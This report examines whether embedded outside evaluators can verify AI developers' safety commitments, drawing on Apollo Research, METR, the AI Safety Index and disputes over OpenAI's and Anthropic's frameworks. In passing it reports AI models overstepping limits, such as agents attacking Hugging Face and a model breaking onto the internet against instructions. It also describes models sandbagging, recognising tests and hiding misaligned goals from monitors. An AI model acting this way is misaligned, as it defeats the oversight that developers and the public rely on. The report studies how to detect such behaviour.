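# Whether embedded evaluators can verify that an AI developer keeps its safety commitments

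## What embedded evaluators are asked to do

An embedded evaluator is a person from an outside organisation who works inside an AI developer for a sustained period, with access to non-public systems, records and staff. (OpenAI prefers the term "embedded assessor".) The arrangement is new to the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to adopt it in September 2026. The evaluators are meant to check that the companies keep their safety commitments and to find dangers the companies have overlooked.

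The proposal comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up, because AI systems had begun to help build their own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Competitors and the public have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if nobody outside the company can tell whether it is kept. His plan therefore put embedded evaluators first, ahead of common standards among companies in democratic countries and any agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to that part immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the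 access would be permanent.

Under the proposal, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers intend) both during training and in the finished model. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the sort of organisation he had in mind, and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company really follows the practices it claims to follow. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that he also wanted them free to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay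 reads like a Cold War playbook* recounts that in June he had still asked for something closer to aircraft certification, with mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block a model. Unlike inspectors of that sort, who examine a product, embedded evaluators would also examine the company while it is still making the product.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day, calling "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and adding "we will do the same", according to *We must slow the pace*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Guardian report. Employee-like access means access to code, training records, internal discussion and colleagues comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. According to the summary in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic described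 it as a chance to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI announced its first arrangements in November, and many safety researchers thought they fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both schemes are voluntary, as is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei (2026) has since listed embedded evaluators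 among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Why inside access matters

Outside testers have often worked on a model's final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues against relying on such tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had a stake in this conclusion because it had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. The paper bases its argument on three limits of final tests, and there is independent evidence for at least two of them.

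One limit is that developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a model could do serious damage there by setting up a rogue deployment inside the company or tampering with the training of its successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on a public site. Both involved internal models that the public never had, so a test of the release version would have come too late.

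Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls around a model, which final tests of the model also can't reveal. Apollo Research gave as examples whether the company's monitors cover all deployments and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly.

The remaining limit is evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and models that present themselves as more cooperative than they are. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and that figure counts only the suspicion the model voiced. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of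 the internal representations associated with such suspicion, the model voiced it much less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. By early 2026, Apollo Research was citing evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, which draws on the developer's own report on the model.

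Inside access reduces this last difficulty but does not remove it. An evaluator who can read the records of a model's ordinary work can see what the model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo Research (2026) has also asked for "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But a model that can recognise a test might also recognise when it is being monitored, and in that case the evaluator has the same doubt as the developer.

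*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency helps but is not enough, because many of the relevant details in a company's records are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. An outside expert is supposed to fill that gap by reading the confidential material and publishing a conclusion. The public then has to trust the expert instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the expert has seen enough and is free to speak.

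### How a commitment gets verified

A safety commitment is a developer's public statement of what it will or will not do to limit the risks of its AI systems. The main commitments are in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's policy requires the company to introduce extra safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk.

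Few commitments can be checked as written. Someone first has to turn the commitment into a claim, a statement by the developer specific enough for evidence to support or refute it. The evidence has to be complete, so that nothing that would refute the claim is missing, and authentic, so that the records describe what really happened. Someone then has to judge whether the claim holds, fails, or can't be settled by the evidence. An error in an early step invalidates the later ones, even if they are done carefully.

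Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the whole exercise on verifying or falsifying a developer's claims in this way. A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), supplies four of them. They concern scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and in particular attempts by a model to subvert the developer's means of controlling it. The developer must be able to claim that:

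1. training gave the model no incentive to subvert;
2. strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that it has no propensity to do so;
3. it never attempted subversion during internal deployment;
4. the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Apollo Research is now examining these four areas inside OpenAI, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced.

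The wording of such claims affects what an evaluator can verify. The claim about evaluations concerns what the tests suggest, so an evaluator could fully confirm it while the model schemes undetected. The claim about internal deployment contains the word "never", so an evaluator would need a complete record to support it, and a single counterexample would refute it.

Suppose a developer makes the commitment, "We monitor every internal use of the model." This is hard to check because each of its main words could mean several things. "Use" might cover only staff chat sessions, or also automated agents, test runs and a researcher who loads a checkpoint directly on the company's machines. "The model" might mean the version intended for release, or every checkpoint and every variant without safeguards. "Monitor" might mean that a computer stores a log, that another program reads the log, or that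 a person reviews whatever the program flags. A usable claim would be that, during October, every job that loaded any checkpoint of the model sent its full record to the monitoring system, and a member of staff reviewed every alert within a day.

A monitoring log contains only the jobs that reached the monitor. To check whether the log is complete, the evaluator needs a second list from an independent source, such as the company's records of how it allocates computing power. If those records show that 40 jobs loaded the model in October and the monitoring log shows 37, the evaluator has three jobs to ask about. The range of access therefore matters more than the number of documents, because an evaluator with only the monitoring log could read every line without learning that anything was missing.

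Evaluators cannot verify a claim about every case by checking a sample. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If each case was a single run, an evaluator who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have missed all three about 98% of the time. Someone therefore has to search the whole record, which is too large for people to read. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident used other AI agents to look for harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged the limits and biases of this method, so someone has to check the search tool as well.

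Authenticity is a separate matter, and it can fail without anyone lying. In one of OpenAI's outside evaluations, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target in the exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. Every document describing that test would have contained the same error, even though its writer believed it. SC Media's columnist recommends that each evaluation leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, in what configuration and on whose approval, much like the records engineers keep of software changes. In the monitoring example, the evaluator could go further and personally run a few jobs by different routes, then look for them in the log. This back-check, a second measurement by someone else, would test whether the first report was true.

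On a literal reading, the three missing jobs refute the claim. But each may have been a two-minute trial by an engineer who forgot a setting, or one may have been an agent that ran for a week with access to the company's code. The evaluator still has to decide which of these the commitment was meant to prevent. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

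An evaluator's judgement is useful to outsiders only if they hear of it, and the terms of the evaluator's agreement with the developer affect what they hear. A redaction is the removal of material from a report before publication at the developer's request. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer that something is true, used where the evaluator cannot establish it independently. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include both. Under those terms, what staff say in conversation may enter a report only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it by other means. An attestation has some value, since a false formal statement carries more risk for the developer than a vague one, but a reader should count it as the developer's claim and not as the evaluator's finding.

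### Procedures, conditions and levels of risk

Some commitments are easier to verify than others. The easiest are promises to carry out a procedure, such as running a given set of tests before release or having a named officer sign off a risk report. Procedures leave dated records, and the people who took part can describe what happened. The evaluator compares the records with the developer's claim and talks to a few of the participants separately. The records cannot establish that the procedure did any good, because a committee can meet and minute its discussion but still approve whatever it is given.

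Other commitments are promises to keep a system in a stated condition. The monitoring commitment is one example, and a promise that no single employee can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is another. The condition has to hold all the time, and a visit establishes little about the weeks before and after it. The evaluator therefore needs the configuration history, logs that cover the whole period, and the freedom to test without notice. A long stay helps in checking such commitments, but the evaluator still needs to test the system under attack, because a safeguard may be switched on everywhere and still be easy to get round. Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that summer.

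The third kind of commitment is to keep risk below a set level, for instance by not deploying a model unless the chance of catastrophic misuse is very low. Commitments of this kind matter most, and the other two kinds exist largely to support them. Risk commitments are also by far the hardest to verify, because risk concerns what might happen, including in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and no company record can settle that. The evidence consists of test results and arguments about what they imply for the world outside the tests. Even an evaluator with full access to the company can only assess the same evidence the developer has.

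Tests fall short partly because it takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a failure has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, at the usual 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. Evaluation awareness undermines the second assumption. On the first, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford,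 said in the same report that the difficulty grows as testing moves from a model to a system to many agents acting together.

An embedded evaluator can still check, for a commitment of this sort, that the developer ran the tests it cites, that it did not leave out unfavourable ones, and that its argument follows from them. These checks verify the developer's reasoning about the risk. Whether the risk is in fact below the level remains a matter of expert opinion, and a report that does not make this distinction clear would reassure the public more than the evidence justifies.

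### Compliance and blind spots

Everything so far concerns compliance, where the evaluator checks a list of the developer's promises. Amodei's proposal also asks evaluators to report incidents and assess the alignment of a model in training, which both involve matters that the promises may not cover. These can include blind spots, which are failures or risks that the developer's own tests, monitoring and staff have not noticed, so nobody can list them in advance.

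Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know. That is the right aim for checking compliance, but it is not enough for finding blind spots, because even closing the gap entirely would only give evaluators the company's own knowledge. The test environment with the unexpected internet connection was one such blind spot, so an evaluator who asked for the company's list of known problems would have received an honest list that omitted it.

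Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots." An engineer may know, for example, that a monitor has been unreliable since the spring without having connected this to the safety framework. Von Arx also complained that OpenAI's assessors could not read the company's internal messages, where staff mention such problems to one another. METR's approach to incidents is closer to an investigation than an audit. According to Tom's Guide, it combines transcripts, interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

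Checking compliance and looking for blind spots call for different scopes, meaning the models, periods, records and questions that the company's agreement with the evaluator lets the evaluator examine. A narrow, fixed scope suits compliance checks because it makes the claims precise, lets both sides prepare, and protects secrets that have no bearing on those claims. But it can also exclude problems that nobody anticipated. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as issues emerge and set their own criteria. Finding no problems also means different things in the two tasks. It is good evidence of compliance when the evaluator has checked a claim against complete evidence, but in a search for blind spots it may only mean that the evaluator shares them.

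### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, eight months before Amodei's essay, sets out a scale for how much confidence such work deserves. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and higher levels require the auditor to have more access. By frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues mean that outsiders with extensive, secure access to a developer's confidential information rigorously check what it claims about safety and security, and also judge its models and conduct by whatever standards apply. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would be among the auditors.

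At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper regards this as the best existing practice at the time of writing and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, which the paper proposes as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper considers neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

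The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the assurance sought. Auditors would also have to be independent, meaning free from ties of money, ownership, career or friendship that could bias their findings. They would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between auditor and developer in either direction would have to observe a waiting period.

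Employee-like access, if a company really grants it, corresponds most closely to AAL-2. It gives the evaluator non-public records and a view of the whole organisation, and lets them check some statements that an AAL-1 auditor would have to accept. It cannot by itself reach AAL-4, because ordinary employees see only the systems their work requires, take the rest on trust, and so cannot rule out deception by their employer. To go further, an evaluator would need ways to confirm that the records provided are complete. Brundage and colleagues leave those methods to a programme of research and early pilots.

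## Checking commitments from public documents

Anyone can check some of an AI developer's commitments without its permission. The large American developers publish their safety frameworks and, with most major models, a system card that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Someone who uses only these documents needs no agreement with the company, so the company can't narrow the scope, pay for the work or edit the findings. But they also see nothing the company keeps private, so they have even less information than an auditor at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. Embedded evaluators are worthwhile only if they add to what can be checked from public documents.

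### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on these commitments.

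The White House text gave no test for whether a company had met a commitment, so the researchers wrote one. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and set criteria for each indicator. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole group then settled the disagreements. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

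The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where ten or eleven of them got zero. The paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another, so the average for this commitment is either 17% or 23%. Scores averaged 34% for rewarding people who report flaws and 35% for red teaming.

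These figures measure disclosure. A score of 1 means the researchers found a public company document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes, and a score of 0 means they found none. A company with an excellent programme to catch employees who try to steal model weights would score 0 if it kept quiet about the programme to avoid helping thieves, the same score as a company with no such programme. OpenAI scored 0 on this indicator and Anthropic scored 1 because its security standard mentions an insider risk programme, but these scores don't show whose weights were safer.

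Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything. They defend their method by pointing out that the companies made these promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. That is a fair reason to score disclosure, but a score of 0 leaves open whether the company kept its commitment.

A score of 1 can also mislead. Watermarking scored highest, at 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and earned the points without having to do anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Every score of 1 also depends on the company's document being true.

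Public documents are more useful for exposing a claim that the company's own papers don't support. Salesforce said that it met the commitment on outside reporting through its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who find security flaws. The researchers withheld the point because they found no statement that the scheme covered Salesforce's AI systems, though Salesforce may well have accepted reports about them anyway.

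### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) combines public evidence with a survey of AI companies, intended to learn more than they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and journalism, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

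| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
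| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also ranked as the top five, though Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but the ranking also partly rewards disclosure, because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators and gives the graders more to credit.

The survey covers matters on which companies publish little: protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before release, safeguards on internal use, and plans for emergencies. Its most useful answers are the unflattering ones, which deserve some trust because a company has little reason to invent an answer that makes it look worse. OpenAI replied that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. Apollo Research bases its case for embedded evaluation on this gap. OpenAI also said that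 it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

Answers that flatter the company deserve less trust. The survey asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice, which is very close to what embedded evaluators are supposed to find out. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". OpenAI may have been further behind, or it may have read the options more strictly. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were supposed to say which elements were still missing, but the printed answers from Anthropic and Meta name none. The survey also asked whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. The Index prints Google DeepMind's answer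 under OpenAI's name, so readers can't tell what OpenAI said.

The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Averaging the views of several experts reduces the influence of any one expert's quirks, but it does not correct for a false statement that all of them read.

The Index goes beyond the White House study because its experts also judge whether the promises are any good. A company with a weak framework can therefore get a poor grade even if it follows the framework fully. The experts complained that companies seldom set numerical thresholds, so outsiders have little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Outsiders can judge a framework's quality as well as the company's staff can, because both have the same text, but they may disagree among themselves about what it means.

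### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI therefore took the precaution of "activating the associated safeguards".

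According to Fortune (2026), the framework at the time barred OpenAI from releasing a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place. The dispute was over which safeguards it required. Some safeguards are directed at people who might misuse the model, and OpenAI described several of these, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. Others, known as misalignment safeguards, are directed at the model itself, in case it deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the High rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It based the complaint on a new Californian law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

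OpenAI denied any violation, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying that it had clarified the intent in the system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that he had read the relevant documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that even if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

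The Midas Project reads the rule as breached if OpenAI treated the model as High and the misalignment safeguards were missing. OpenAI reads it as breached only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The High rating was public and nobody contested it, so the open questions are whether the safeguards were missing, whether the model had long-range autonomy, and what the rule means.

An evaluator inside OpenAI could have used deployment records and a few interviews to establish which safeguards were running on the day of release. The Midas Project could say only that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the safeguards at issue. OpenAI replied that it did not need them, which suggests but does not confirm that they were absent. The system card does not resolve the question, because "the associated safeguards" could mean all of those in the framework or only those that OpenAI thought applied.

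Inside access would have given an evaluator better, but not conclusive, evidence on autonomy. OpenAI relied on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and on proxy tests, which measure something easier to test that OpenAI expects to track autonomy. The Midas Project had only the indirect argument that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An evaluator could have examined the raw test results, asked whether any experts dissented, and set the model longer tasks. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and an evaluator would have had none either.

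OpenAI also seems to have applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability, but on autonomy it was satisfied that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability in proxy tests. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have struggled to rule out that capability too, and even its own reading of the framework would then have required the safeguards. Whether the framework requires the same caution in both cases is also open to interpretation.

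An evaluator could have read drafts and internal messages to learn how staff understood the rule before the launch. OpenAI's defence would look sincere if staff had worked with the "in conjunction with" reading for months, but like an excuse if they had planned misalignment safeguards and dropped them as the release date approached. These records would be good evidence of whether the company was honest, but they would not settle what OpenAI had promised, because the public had only the published words to rely on. An evaluator can report that the company complied on one reading and not on the other, which is more useful than silently picking one, but someone with the authority to interpret the framework has to choose between them. In practice that is usually the company that wrote it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the same complaint,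 that companies write the standards by which others grade them.

The argument came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's internal models had escaped their test environments. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them appeared to have reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity level, at which OpenAI must put safeguards in place before development can continue. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and what safeguards it planned. Calvin had to ask through a magazine, whereas an embedded evaluator could have asked to see the company's own classification of the model.

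### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can also change the text of its commitments. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy tied safeguards to capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever Anthropic's scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

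The new version removed that commitment, which was one of the most important that anyone could have verified. Anthropic confirmed in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, that it would no longer pause scaling or delay new models even where development had overtaken its safety measures. According to the Future of Life Institute, the policy now provides for Anthropic to consider a pause instead, depending on what its competitors do. The policy does include a good deal of verification, with a named officer responsible for it, outside checks on whether Anthropic follows its procedures, and external review of its risk reports.

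Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) describes the rewrite as an effort to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while less careful rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the developer loses whatever influence it had. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments.

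Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. One of the Index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. The panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for frameworks, but the Index recommends that the company reverse the change. The critics have a point about competition, because it was foreseeable in 2023 and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Still, Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, which is better than leaving it on paper with no intention of honouring it.

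Whether this was a breach depends on whether the commitment is the policy as it stands on a given day or the assurance that the public took from it. Anthropic amended the policy by a route that the policy allowed, but it withdrew the assurance when it became inconvenient. An evaluator who checks compliance will normally work with the policy as it stands. If Anthropic had kept training more powerful models after a model's capabilities overtook its safeguards, an evaluator would have had to report a breach in January 2026. In March the same conduct might have complied in full, so an evaluator could have accurately reported no violations.

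Finding changes to a developer's commitments requires comparing the current text with earlier versions. Outsiders can do this without any access to the developer, provided the old versions remain available. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Anthropic last updated the page on its safety policy on 26 May 2026, three months after version 3.0 of the policy appeared, so any finding of compliance should name the version it applies to.

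Outsiders can't see why a developer changed a rule when it did. If Anthropic had a model in training in early 2026 that was about to trigger the old pledge, the change would look much worse than if the nearest such model had been a year away. An embedded evaluator could check this from training plans and internal discussion, but only if the evaluator's scope includes how the company writes its policy as well as whether it follows it.

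The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Conditional promises like this are harder to verify, even from inside the company. An evaluator at OpenAI could read every record the company holds and still not know whether a rival had really dropped a safeguard. The evaluator would also need access to the rival, or would have to rely on what the rival chose to publish.

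## METR's reviews of evidence supplied by developers

An evaluator outside a company can see more than the public does if the developer shares confidential material for review. METR has reviewed such material from Anthropic since August 2025 and later collected similar material from OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although the companies give it access to their models. The developer still chooses most of what METR sees, so a review's value depends on how well METR can judge evidence it did not select.

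### Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's first review for Anthropic concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data or plant a hidden flaw in code. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

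As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let METR speak with Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

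METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model could hide bad motives only by devising a strategy without writing down any of its reasoning, which Opus 4 could not do. METR replied that a model might not need a strategy, because training could teach it to leave certain thoughts out of its written reasoning. The model might also learn to recognise tests without writing that down, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company assumed. METR still thought this unlikely, given the limited abilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models.

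An early draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. Readers get a better report but can no longer see the argument Anthropic first thought sufficient. METR (2026) avoided this problem with the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's 11 February version and its 3 March revision.

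METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical than the 2025 review. METR again accepted that the risk was very low, after asking Anthropic about more than two dozen points. But it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, and METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion about the risk because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

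METR relied even more on evidence from public use in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It based its conclusion instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anyone could have made the second observation. Such evidence is also unavailable before release, when a company most needs an assessment, and is never available for a model that the company uses only internally.

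Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. It had already disclosed in the model's system card that five of them first answered differently, and that it had followed up with those five. Three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. METR saw the survey form and found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The answer of an employee who put the chance at 45% would therefore have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.

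METR also learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. Anthropic's statement about all 16 was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected the company to correct it. Readers of the public report could not have found this error. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it could not check this against the messages because it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

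### The assurance checklist

Some of the facts that METR's conclusions depended on were known only to Anthropic. For the 2025 review, METR therefore asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", which is a set of attestations on points that METR would otherwise have had to assume. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- no training had silently reduced a capability relevant to the company's safety thresholds;
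- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally;
- nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training, and monitoring should have detected this if it had happened;
- training had not directly penalised the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for mentioning scheming or deception;
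- Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be.

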